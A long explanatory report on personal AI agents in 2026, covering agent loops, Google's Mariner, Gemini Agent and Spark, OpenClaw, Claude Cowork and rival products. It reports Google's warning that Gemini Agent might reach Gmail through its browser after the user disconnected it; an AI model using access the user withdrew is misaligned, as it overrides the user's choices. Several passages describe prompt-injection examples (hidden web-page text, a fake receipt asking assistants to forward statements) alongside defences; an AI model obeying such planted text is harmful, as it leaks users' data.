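# Google's Remy Agent, Gemini Spark and the 2026 Competition in Personal AI Agents

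## What a personal AI agent is and how it carries out a task

In early May 2026, Business Insider reported that Google employees were testing Remy, an AI system that Google described internally as a "24/7 personal agent for work, school, and daily life", according to 9to5Google's *Google preps ‘Gemini Agent’ as your ’24/7 digital partner’* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s Gemini May Be Getting a 24/7 AI Agent Called ‘Remy’* (2026) explained that the news drew attention because OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, had gone viral, and because Google's yearly developer conference was later that month. Google had also just moved developers off Project Mariner, its earlier web-browsing agent, and Android Authority's *Google may already be testing a 'deeply integrated' agentic solution* (2026) presented Remy as a possible answer to OpenClaw.

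A personal agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks in a person's own accounts and apps, often while the person is away. If someone asks for help cancelling a gym membership, a chatbot lists the steps for them to follow, while an agent looks up the membership number in their email, opens the gym's website and fills in the form. Both can run on the same large language model, a program trained to read and write text. *Building effective agents*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model decides which steps to take and which tools to use. It calls a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance.

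### The loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs it step by step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents broadly follow it. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs that tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model writes a message, which may be an answer or a question, instead of another tool request.

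Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's dentist appointment to next week. The agent reads the goal, then gathers context by searching the calendar for the appointment and for free hours next week. It chooses a tool, in this case the dentist's booking page, and picks a new slot. Then it reloads the page to check that the new time appears. If somebody else has taken the slot, the agent repeats the process with another. If every remaining slot clashes with a work meeting, it asks the user what to do.

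The checking step is important because small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will finish a 50-step task without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times is 0.605). Anthropic therefore recommends that agents get "ground truth" from the outside world at every step, and that developers set limits such as a maximum number of rounds. The amount of text a model can take in at once, its context window, is also limited. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and fill that window, so Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Anything left out of the shorter version, including a user's instruction, no longer guides the agent.

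*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) compares the model to a draft horse and the harness to the straps that tie it to the cart. Under its definition, a harness needs a loop, tools, a way to manage what enters the context window, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. The choice of harness can greatly affect how many tasks a model completes. In *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of 440 desktop tasks when it worked through the screen and 24.3% of the same tasks when it worked through typed commands.

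### Three ways of acting

An agent that works through the screen receives a picture of the page or program, decides where to click or what to type, and then receives a new picture. The main advantage of this method is that the agent can use any website a person can, whether or not the site's owner has prepared for it.

The second way is to call a service directly. The service publishes a list of operations, such as "find a table" and "book a table", and the agent sends a structured request and gets structured data back. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for such calls. Two Anthropic engineers designed it, and the company released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) likens it to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices. Linking ten assistants to a hundred services would take a thousand custom connections without a standard, but with MCP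 each assistant needs one client and each service one server, 110 pieces of software in all. In July 2026 the standard's maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that its main software kits had close to half a billion monthly downloads. The number of services is probably a better guide to what a consumer can reach. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put it at over 950 in Claude's directory.

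An agent can also run commands on a computer, either single instructions or short programs it writes for the task. A program of a few lines can rename 400 holiday photos by date in seconds, a job that would take a person an afternoon of clicking.

Direct calls have been much faster than web pages where both were available. In the shopping tests in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), agents that used the shops' web pages took an average of 281 seconds per task and used about 225,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Agents that used MCP took 57 seconds and used 122,000 tokens.

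Results are more mixed when agents that use screens are compared with agents that use commands. Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds on the same tasks, with the same starting conditions and scoring. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2%, though the command agent took less than half as long. Of 80 failed command runs examined, 93.8% failed because a command was missing or did not work as documented, whereas screen agents mostly got lost in long sequences of operations or never found the right control. When the researchers added the missing commands, the command agent's score rose to 69.3%. That figure is an upper bound, because they used the scoring checks to identify the missing commands. They also barred the agents from writing their own programs, which real personal agents are often allowed to do.

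An agent's performance also depends on the kind of task. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks chosen to suit commands, and the command agents took about half as many steps as the screen agents. Their lead in completion rate was widest on tasks that required totalling and ranking (roughly 52 percentage points) or filtering by several conditions (41 points). No screen agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps.

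These gaps have been closing. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran recent Gemini models through a screen and through direct text calls and found success rates within four points of each other. Their tasks, such as steering through a simulated building, are very different from errands, but the paper also cites a separate 2026 evaluation in which the strongest agents did as well or better through the screen. The remaining differences are mostly in speed and cost. Cost also varies by task between the methods that don't use a screen. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026), agents with matched abilities used more tokens through MCP than through commands on some tasks and fewer on others. Most personal agents combine all three methods.

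### On the user's machine or in the company's cloud

OpenClaw is the standard example of a local agent. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a self-hosted assistant that takes requests through ordinary messaging apps and can send email, control a browser and work with the files on the user's device. A local agent's harness runs on the user's machine, but its model often runs elsewhere. Codex, for example, also runs on the user's machine but sends its prompts over the internet to a remote model. Anything the agent puts into a prompt, such as a bank statement, therefore leaves the device too.

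A cloud agent runs on the company's computers. Gemini Spark, the personal agent that Google announced in May 2026, is a cloud agent, and Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) says it keeps working after the user closes the laptop. However, a cloud agent has less direct access to the user's own files and signed-in accounts. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that Spark can use a browser on the user's computer or a remote one. The local browser gives Spark access to every site where the user is signed in, but the computer has to stay awake. The remote browser works even when the computer is asleep, but if a site requires a password, the task stops until the user steps in.

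Local agents are also easier for outsiders to examine. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) compares its own assistant with OpenClaw, which anyone can install. It could not include commercial assistants in the comparison because they run only inside their makers' services.

### Memory, skills, schedules and stopping points

The prompt is the agent's short-term memory. Anything that should outlast a task has to be saved in a file or database so that the harness can put it back into a later prompt. For example, a traveller who mentions that she wants aisle seats should not have to repeat it for her next flight. OpenClaw keeps this kind of information in plain text files. In a fresh installation, *MacAgentBench* (2026) found seven of these files, with names such as USER and IDENTITY, at the end of the standing instructions, along with a list of 53 skills.

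A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring kind of task. In one of Google's examples, the agent searches the inbox for messages from a child's school, pulls out the deadlines and sends both parents a daily digest. A schedule or trigger starts a task without a new request, at a set time ("every day at 8 a.m.") or after an event ("when my flight is delayed"). Google describes the task as what the user wants, the schedule as when it happens, and the skill as how the agent does it.

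At a confirmation step, the agent must get the user's approval before continuing. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the help page for an earlier Google agent, gives an example in which the agent fills in an order for an iced latte and leaves the last tap to the customer. Developers can build this step by writing "always ask before buying" into the prompt and relying on the model to comply, or by having ordinary code block every purchase until the user presses a button. De Macedo argues for using code in sensitive places, reasoning that polite instructions are the weakest controls. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a service can also respond to a call by requesting an answer from the user before it proceeds, and the agent's software then repeats the call with that answer attached.

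Confirmation steps are also one defence against prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in an email, page or file for instructions. For example, a restaurant's web page might include a line in white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to send the visitor's contacts to a certain address. The visitor wouldn't see the line, but the agent would read it. This is dangerous because the harness adds whatever a tool returns to the same prompt that holds the user's request. Labels in the prompt can mark the source of each piece of text, but they only work if the model follows them.

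### One task from start to finish

Google's announcement of Spark includes a task that uses nearly all of this: reading monthly credit card statements to flag new or hidden subscription fees. The example is slightly awkward because Google advises users on its help page to avoid schedules that draw on information they find sensitive, and many people would consider card statements highly sensitive. Google describes the task in one line, but the actions it lists for Spark are enough to work out how an agent could do it.

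The user writes something like, "On the 5th of every month, check my new card statement and tell me about any subscription that is new or has gone up." The date sets the schedule. On its first run, the agent reads old statements for comparison, ideally a full year of them, since a yearly fee appears only once a year. It lists the known subscriptions in a spreadsheet with the merchant, amount and interval, and this spreadsheet is its memory for the task. The rules for what counts as a subscription can become a skill.

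On the 5th the agent searches the mailbox for the bank's message. If the statement is attached, the agent can read it there. If the bank sends only a notice and a link, the agent has to go to the bank's website and should stop at the sign-in page. Google tells users to take over the browser and type the password there, never into the conversation with the agent. A run that starts before breakfast will therefore wait until the user signs in. Users who don't want that, or who would rather keep the agent out of their bank account, can save the statement to an online folder each month and let the agent read it from there.

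The next step is the comparison, which involves filtering and totalling, so a short program suits it better than clicking through a spreadsheet. The agent extracts the date, merchant and amount of every charge. It can check its work by confirming that purchases, fees and refunds add up to the totals printed on the statement. If they fall $14.99 short, it has probably missed a line and should go back to look for it.

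A price rise is easy to spot because the same merchant appears with a larger amount. A new subscription is harder to spot because its first charge looks like any single purchase on the statement, and the merchant's name there may not match the brand the customer knows. The agent needs other evidence, such as an email from around the same date saying that a free trial has ended. Without it, the agent should label the charge a "possible subscription".

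Searching the mailbox is also the weak point, because anyone can send the user an email. An attacker could send a fake receipt containing an instruction for AI assistants to forward the latest statement to a "billing department". The user's request doesn't require sending a statement to anyone, so a well-designed harness would either give the agent no tool for sending email during this task or hold the message until the user had seen it.

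The agent has permission to change very little. It adds new entries to its own spreadsheet, and the user may have to confirm even that, since Google says modifying the user's data can require confirmation. The agent then tells the user about a new $14.99 charge from a video service, probably because a trial ended, and an increase in the gym fee from $30 to $34. It should also report in months with no new fees, so the user knows the task didn't fail.

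If the user replies "cancel the video one", that starts a new task that needs more permission than the first. The agent has to log in to an account, decline any discount the company offers to keep the customer, and submit a form that may end access immediately or incur a fee. Before submitting the form, it should show the user which account it is about to cancel, when the cancellation takes effect and what it will cost, then wait for the user to confirm.

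## Google's browser agent Project Mariner, December 2024 to May 2026

Google announced Project Mariner in December 2024 as an early research prototype of a browser agent, a program that looks at web pages and clicks and types as a person would. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (2024), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote that Mariner explored "the future of human-agent interaction, starting with your browser". He thought the prototype showed that an agent could navigate the web, but admitted that it was slow and sometimes inaccurate. He expected it to improve rapidly.

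### How Mariner worked

The first version was an experimental Chrome extension for trusted testers. It processed the screen image as well as the page's text, code, images and forms. Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* divides the agent's work into observing what is on the page, planning a series of steps towards the user's goal and carrying them out. The agent shows the user an outline of its decisions as it works.

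Mariner took a new screenshot after each click or piece of typing, as screen agents usually do. *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) describes a model that also receives the page's address and a history of recent actions, and that can attach a request for the user's approval to an action. Versions of this model also powered Mariner.

In one of Google's demonstrations, Mariner finds a family recipe in Google Drive, notes which ingredients the user is missing and adds them to a cart on Instacart, a grocery delivery site. Google didn't publish a count of the steps, but if each ingredient takes three actions (clicking the search box, typing the name and clicking "add"), six ingredients would take 18, not including finding the recipe or closing any pop-up windows.

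The first version of Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the browser's active tab, and it asked the user for final confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as a purchase. Google was also training the model to prioritise the user's instructions over any in a website or email, as a defence against prompt injection.

### Ten tasks at once

In May 2025 Google opened Mariner to US subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, which cost $250 a month according to heise online's *Google I/O*. This release is probably why some later coverage gives 2025 as the year Mariner first appeared. The agent no longer had to occupy the user's own tab because it ran on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. It could handle up to ten tasks at once, subject to available capacity, according to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*. Users could watch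 each task live, pause it, take over the controls or replay the steps afterwards. When Mariner needed user input, it paused the task and listed it under "Needs attention".

In *Google I/O 2025*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2025), also introduced "teach and repeat", in which a user demonstrates a task once and the agent learns a plan for similar ones. The user recorded the screen in Chrome while explaining each step aloud. Mariner turned the recording into a written list of steps, which the user could edit, reorder and run again. This was an early form of the skills that later agents use, although it started from a demonstration rather than written instructions.

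Google told users to supervise Mariner closely during important tasks and on websites that held sensitive data. It warned that the agent might fail to ask for confirmation when it should, and that the safety features were no substitute for the user's oversight. For users who followed this advice, running ten tasks at once could save time on simple searches, such as for a birthday present, but not on errands in signed-in accounts, which they had to watch.

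The benchmark scores from this period are now mainly of historical interest. In December 2024 Google reported that Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of complete tasks on real websites, and called the result state of the art. In October 2025 VentureBeat reported 79.9% on the same benchmark for the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, against 69.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 61.0% for OpenAI's agent. The lower score doesn't show that Google's agents had got worse, because another company, Browserbase, ran the later tests on a different system. Browserbase also found that Google's model succeeded on 65.7% of attempts at a second set of web tasks, Online-Mind2Web. Google's own chart for that benchmark shows accuracy above 70% and a delay of about 225 seconds, presumably per task, which Google presented as the fastest among the models it compared.

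### Why clicking was slow and expensive

A person could do the four-minute task in one minute. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found much longer delays in two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, which were timed on 39 desktop tasks. An agent took 12 minutes to change two paragraphs to double spacing, which should take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds. Taking screenshots and performing actions used only about 1% of GTA1's time and 3% of Agent S2's. Nearly all the rest went on calls to large models, which planned each step and then judged the options or reviewed the result.

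Those calls also became slower and more expensive as a task went on, because each prompt contained the history of all earlier steps. Suppose an agent adds one screenshot per step and keeps them all. The first call contains one screenshot, the second contains two, and by the thirtieth step the agent has sent 1 + 2 + ... + 30 = 465 screenshots. A 60-step task would take 1,830, about four times as many for twice the steps. Developers can limit this growth by discarding old screenshots. Aggarwal and Welleck's agent, for instance, dropped the oldest ten whenever it had accumulated twenty.

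GTA1 cost an average of $2.43 per task. This is better read as a high estimate than a typical cost, because at every step a model generated four candidate actions and a model then chose among them. Even a tenth of that cost would be a lot to pay for an errand that a user wants done every morning.

Agents also took unnecessary steps. Abhyankar and colleagues had two graduate students write out the shortest practical route through each of 369 tasks and concluded that the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as needed. This probably overstates the number of wasted steps, because it comes from dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by an efficiency score that also penalizes steps spent on failed tasks. The 4.3 figure also assumes that an agent could perform several actions from a single screenshot, such as clicking a text field, typing and pressing Enter.

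In one failed run, GTA1's task was to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. The planning model correctly gave the instruction to click the list of search engines, but the smaller model that converted this instruction into screen coordinates kept returning a point near the tabs at the top of the window. The agent repeated the mistake for 18 steps, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. It eventually reached its 100-step limit, having wasted 72 steps in loops like this one.

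### How errors add up

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) points out that a direct call to a service can replace a whole series of menus, text fields and buttons. Fewer steps save time and leave fewer chances for error. Suppose booking a restaurant table takes 30 clicks and keystrokes on the restaurant's website, and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is about 55% (0.98^30). If the restaurant offers direct calls, the agent might need only five: find the restaurant, list the free tables, hold one, enter the guest's name and confirm. At the same 98% reliability per step, it would finish without a mistake about 90% of the time.

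The calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that each has the same chance of success, and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. It also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, which is too pessimistic, because an agent that clicks the wrong date can often see the error in the next screenshot and go back. If it repaired half its mistakes, its effective reliability would rise to 99% per step, and it would finish about 74% of the 30-step bookings and 95% of the five-step ones. But mistakes also cluster. In the Bing example, missing one click made the agent very likely to miss the next. In that study's long failed runs, GTA1 recovered from such loops only 54% of the time.

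The most doubtful assumption is that the restaurant offers the right calls. *MCPWorld* (2025) compared agents that used the screen, agents that used MCP, and agents that could use both. The screen agents completed 70.7% of the tasks and the MCP agents only 53.2%, mostly because the available calls didn't cover what the tasks required. Agents with both methods did best, at 75.1%. But as tasks became more complex, the screen agents' success rate fell by about 55% and the MCP agents' by 23%, which is roughly the pattern expected from the sum.

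Results from websites support the same conclusion. IBM's CUGA, a leading browser agent, completed 61.7% of all tasks on the WebArena benchmark but 35.4% of those involving more than one site, according to *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026). In the shopping tests of *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, agents that avoided web pages scored nine points higher on average than agents that browsed. The paper adds that shops have to build and maintain interfaces for agents and may not bother, which is a good reason for an agent to keep the ability to click.

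Browser agents click much more accurately than they did when Mariner was first released. Aggarwal and Welleck write that in 2024 agents often needed numbered labels drawn over the screen, or a separate model, to click the right button. Now the same general model that writes code can also output the coordinates of the click. Speed has been harder to fix. *Efficient GUI Agents*, a September 2026 survey, still lists repeated model calls and long waits between steps among the main problems.

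### Few people kept using them

The clearest usage figures are for a rival of Mariner, ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 to do jobs such as buying the ingredients for a dinner party. According to The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, the agent peaked at four million weekly users among ChatGPT's paying customers around the time of its launch and fell below one million within a few months. The peak was about 11% of the 35 million weekly users who paid for ChatGPT and 0.6% of all 680 million weekly users. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use the agent. These numbers come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project. They circulated again in March 2026, when Google's own retreat became news.

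That person attributed the decline to people not knowing what to do with a general-purpose agent in a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some didn't know the product existed, and that slowness, unreliability and security problems also hurt it. The article also faults the name, because ChatGPT could already browse the web and write code without the "Agent" setting. Some people may therefore have stopped using the product without giving up on the kind of task it did. OpenAI turned to more specialised tools, including one for researching purchases.

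Perplexity, an AI search company, had its own browser agent in Comet. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack et al., 2025) examines who used Comet and for what, based on hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions. One person can account for thousands of interactions, so this total doesn't show whether Comet kept its users better than ChatGPT Agent did.

People were still interested in agents generally. OpenAI's Codex had roughly eight million weekly users by mid-July 2026, according to company counts reported by The Next Web (2026), and OpenAI said that more than a million of them used it for work other than software. Codex ran on newer models by then, so its use of commands alone can't explain its growth.

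### From Mariner to Gemini Agent

Google had begun to combine clicking on web pages with direct calls to online services well before it closed Mariner. In May 2025, Pichai presented a planned "Agent Mode" for the Gemini app, using an apartment search as the example. The agent adjusted the filters on the property site Zillow but used the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to get the listings and book a viewing.

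Gemini Agent followed on 18 November 2025 (Android Authority, *Google debuts Gemini Agent*, 2025). In *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app*, Google described it as "built on insights from Project Mariner". Besides the browser, it could use Gmail, Calendar and Google's research and writing tools. If a user asked it to book a mid-size SUV for under $80 a day, it would find the flight times in their email, compare rental prices on the web and prepare the booking for approval. It could also run scheduled tasks, such as a summary of unread mail every morning at 7.

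Because Gemini Agent could use apps through either a direct connection or its web browser, it could still reach an app through its website after a user disconnected it. Google warned that if a user asked the agent to use Gmail in its browser, it might do so even when the user had disconnected Gmail from Gemini.

On 28 January 2026, Google also added a browser agent called auto browse to Chrome, as Android Authority's *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot* (2026) reported. US subscribers to Google AI Ultra and the cheaper Google AI Pro plan could use it. In *The new era of browsing*, Google wrote that testers had used it to schedule appointments, file expense reports and check whether they had paid their bills. With the user's permission, it could sign in to websites through Google's password manager, which removed one of the interruptions Mariner's users had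 faced.

### The closure

In March 2026 Wired reported that Google had moved some of the Google Labs staff working on Mariner to higher-priority projects. MediaPost's *Google AI Pivot Chases OpenClaw* attributes the report to two people familiar with the matter. A Google spokesperson confirmed the changes. The spokesperson added that Google would use Mariner's ability to operate a computer in its wider agent strategy and had already built some of it into Gemini Agent, according to the passage of Wired's article quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Why New Google-Agent May Be A Pivot Related To OpenClaw Trend*. Search Engine Journal also wrote that many of the staff had joined Gemini Agent, but the quoted passage supports this only for the technology. Mariner still had some official standing. A day after confirming the changes to Wired, Google announced Google-Agent, a label that identifies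 its agents to the websites they visit, and gave Mariner as the example.

Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026, without prior warning according to a PC Mag report quoted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). In a notice on the product's page, Google wrote that "its technology voyaged to other Google products" and suggested Gemini Agent for complex tasks. Mariner's subscribers could probably switch, since both products required an Ultra subscription, a personal account and a location in the United States. However, Google's instructions for Gemini Agent include no way to teach it a task by recording the screen, which Mariner allowed.

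Explanations based on cost, errors or competition came from outside the company, not from the notice or the spokesperson's reported reply. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) pointed to the computing power needed to process screenshots, the resulting slowness, and occasional wrong clicks. It also argued that the industry had moved on to tools such as OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which can change files and write programs. The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI* likewise described browser agents as losing ground to coding tools.

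The technical explanation is plausible, because researchers measured the same faults in similar agents, though not in Mariner itself. It can't fully explain the closure, since Google had extended browser control to a cheaper subscription only three months earlier. The competitive explanation rests mostly on timing. Google's actions fit a narrower explanation, that it gave up a separate product built around the browser but kept browser control for tasks that an agent had no better way to do.

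## OpenClaw, Claude Cowork and other rival agents before May 2026

Journalists who covered the Remy report in early May 2026 compared Google mainly with OpenClaw. Bathgate wrote in *Google is building its own OpenClaw alternative* that Google had no outright alternative to OpenClaw. Anthropic and Microsoft had also introduced new agents since January, and OpenAI had expanded its coding agent beyond coding. Google looked late, given that it had shown Mariner in December 2024. How late it was depends on what those products could do and who could get them.

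### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. He renamed it several times over the next ten weeks. In his announcement on the OpenClaw website, he wrote that Anthropic's lawyers had asked him to reconsider the name "Clawd", a pun on Claude. He and the project's users then picked "Moltbot" in a chat, because lobsters moult as they grow, but he never quite liked how it sounded. On 30 January 2026, three days after that change, he renamed it OpenClaw, this time after a trademark search.

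The main component is the gateway, a program that runs all the time on the user's laptop, a home server or a rented one. It connects the agent to the user's existing messaging apps. Suppose someone sends the agent a WhatsApp message asking it to find last year's insurance letter. The gateway adds the message to that conversation's history, the agent searches the files on the computer at home, and the gateway sends the reply to the same chat. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, direct messages share one main history, while each group chat has its own. The documentation advises anyone who wants tighter security to begin with a list of the phone numbers from which the agent accepts messages. This is sensible because a stranger who can message the agent can try to give it orders.

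The agent can also start work without a message from the user. Its documentation lists scheduled jobs and webhooks, which are signals that another online service sends when something happens, such as a new order in a web shop. The page dates from after May 2026, but the agent was already acting unprompted by February, when Steinberger told Fortune (2026) that it had checked on his well-being after surgery, although he hadn't programmed it to do that.

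OpenClaw doesn't include a model. The user gets an API key, a password that lets software use a company's model for a fee, and can switch to another company's model. The January release added two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Being able to switch became useful when Claude subscriptions stopped covering use through other companies' software, which Ramp (2026), a company that handles business expenses, mentioned as a recent change in a post of 19 May. Anyone who ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription would have had to start paying by the amount of text processed or move to another model.

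The software is free, but it was never easy for the general public to use, since setting it up involves typing commands. According to the documentation, it is intended for developers, "power users" and teams, and installation takes five minutes, which is probably true for those users. Steinberger acknowledged the risks in the January announcement, where he called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry and listed 34 security-related changes to the code. The worst security failures became widely known some weeks later.

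### How fast OpenClaw grew

By 30 January the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and its website had drawn two million visitors in a week. Tianzhou's *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub* reported that it passed 250,000 stars in early March. React, a toolkit for building websites, had taken about 13 years to collect 243,000. In April OpenClaw's GitHub page showed 359,000 stars and 73,100 forks. The daily gain had slowed by then, though only from about 5,000 stars in February to under 4,000.

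Stars are a poor measure of use. A star is a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add in one click, without installing anything. A fork, which copies the code to a user's own account, takes slightly more commitment, and OpenClaw had one fork for every five stars. Neither number shows how many people still had the agent running a month later. The project can't know much about this either, because by default the software sends nothing back except a check for new versions, which users can turn off. The figures do show that a very large number of programmers had noticed OpenClaw, and the big AI companies had too. In March, Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that its founders had built with OpenClaw, according to MediaPost.

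### Steinberger joins OpenAI

On 15 February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He had spent the previous week in San Francisco talking to the major AI laboratories, and Fortune reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had approached him personally. OpenClaw was costing him up to $10,000 a month in server bills. He wrote on his website, steipete, that OpenClaw could have become a huge company, but that he had already spent 13 years building one and didn't want to do it again. He wanted to make "an agent that even my mum can use", and thought this would need much more work on safety as well as access to the newest models and research.

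Steinberger planned to move OpenClaw into a foundation that would keep it open and independent and support more models and companies. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that OpenAI would continue to support the project there. The foundation is now a US nonprofit, and according to the documentation, no AI laboratory owns it. However, OpenAI had some influence because it sponsored the project and employed its founder.

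OpenAI hired OpenClaw's designer but gained no exclusive right to its code. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it, so Google could also have built a product on it. OpenAI's two agent announcements in April, both described below, mention neither the designer nor OpenClaw.

### Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which grew out of its coding agent, Claude Code, on 12 January 2026. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) explains that programmers had quickly begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides code. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, had argued for some time that Claude Code was already a "general agent" for people who knew how to use it, because a program that can run any command can do nearly any computer task. In Willison's view, it mostly needed a different interface, which Cowork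 supplied.

Claude can read, edit and create files in a folder the user picks, and can access other folders only with the user's permission. For instance, it can write a plan for processing photographed receipts, read each picture, and build a spreadsheet of expenses while the user queues up the next job. Connectors link it to outside services through MCP, and a Chrome extension lets it work on websites. Cowork ran its commands inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, which helped to protect the rest of the system from mistakes. The virtual machine didn't protect the chosen folder, and Anthropic warned that Claude could delete files there if it misread an instruction.

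At first only subscribers to the Max plans, at $100 or $200 a month, could use Cowork, and only on a Mac. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, nevertheless wrote that it could threaten dozens of startups. Four days later Anthropic opened it to the $20 Pro plan. Anthropic's *Release notes* and the updates to the launch post give dates for the rest:

- 10 February: a Windows version, with standing instructions that apply to every session or to one folder
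- 24 and 25 February: a marketplace for plugins, then scheduled tasks
- 17 March: a lasting conversation through which users could give Cowork jobs from their phones
- 23 March: a preview of computer use, in which Claude clicks and types in the programs on the screen
- 9 April: general release on Mac and Windows for all paid plans, with controls for company administrators

By early May, Cowork offered much of what had made OpenClaw popular, including work in local files, scheduled tasks and instructions sent from a phone, and it was far easier to install. Its major limitation was that it could do nothing while the user's computer was asleep, which Anthropic fixed only in July.

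Anthropic's browser extension had already gained scheduled tasks in November 2025. In December it added a feature that repeats a task the user has recorded on screen, similar to Mariner's "teach and repeat".

Anthropic published no count of Cowork's users, but *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, which accompanied the April release, reported that the vast majority of use came from outside engineering teams. People in marketing, finance and law mostly gave Claude the tasks around their core work, such as project updates and slides for meetings, rather than the core work itself. One customer, the software company Jamf, turned a seven-part performance review into a guided 45-minute self-evaluation. None of the examples were personal errands, such as booking a dentist appointment. Anthropic chose them, so they are weak evidence of typical results, but they do suggest that Cowork's main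 market was the office.

### OpenAI's agents for programmers and for teams

OpenAI had first tried the consumer market with ChatGPT Agent, which lost most of its users within months. Its next agents grew out of Codex. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), published on 16 April, describes a version of Codex that could use any app on a Mac with its own cursor while the owner kept working. Several agents could do this at once. OpenAI also added more than 90 plugins and a preview of a memory feature. Codex could schedule itself to resume a job later and continue it over days or weeks. It could also suggest tasks to start the day with, based on the user's documents and messages.

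The Codex app had the features of a personal agent, but OpenAI presented it to programmers, more than three million of whom used Codex each week. Most of the plugins it highlighted were for programming. Some parts were also unfinished. The app's browser worked only with pages that programmers were running on their own machines, and users in the European Union and the United Kingdom had to wait for memory and computer use. Still, anyone with a ChatGPT login could download the app, so a determined non-programmer could have used it to deal with email.

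Six days later, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that also used Codex but ran in OpenAI's cloud, so they could keep working while users were away. A team describes a job it does often, and ChatGPT turns the description into an agent with steps, tools and skills. One example collects figures every Friday, draws charts and writes the weekly summary. Another answers employees' questions in Slack, an office messaging service, and files a ticket when it finds a new problem. The team can require the agent to ask before it edits a spreadsheet, sends an email or adds a calendar entry.

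Workspace agents were the closest thing OpenAI had to a "24/7" agent at the time of the Remy report, but private individuals couldn't buy them. OpenAI offered them as a preview to customers on its business and education plans, free until 6 May and then charged through usage-based credits. Each workspace agent belongs to a team and follows that team's procedures, whereas a personal agent needs information about one person's habits and accounts.

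### Microsoft's agents and the models behind them

Microsoft announced a consumer agent, Copilot Tasks, on 26 February 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot Tasks* describes it as a to-do list that completes itself, using its own computer and browser. Its examples are more domestic than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The agent could watch hotel prices and rebook when they fell, find a plumber, or cancel unused subscriptions. It would ask before spending money or sending a message. Windows Central contrasted it with the older Copilot Actions, which works in front of the user, while Tasks does more in the background.

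Microsoft's Tasks came closest of the rival products to the description of Remy. But Microsoft launched it as a preview for a small group, with a waitlist, and promised to admit more people over the following weeks. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reviewed the consumer business for investors on 29 April, he talked about Windows, Xbox, Bing and Edge, and didn't mention Tasks.

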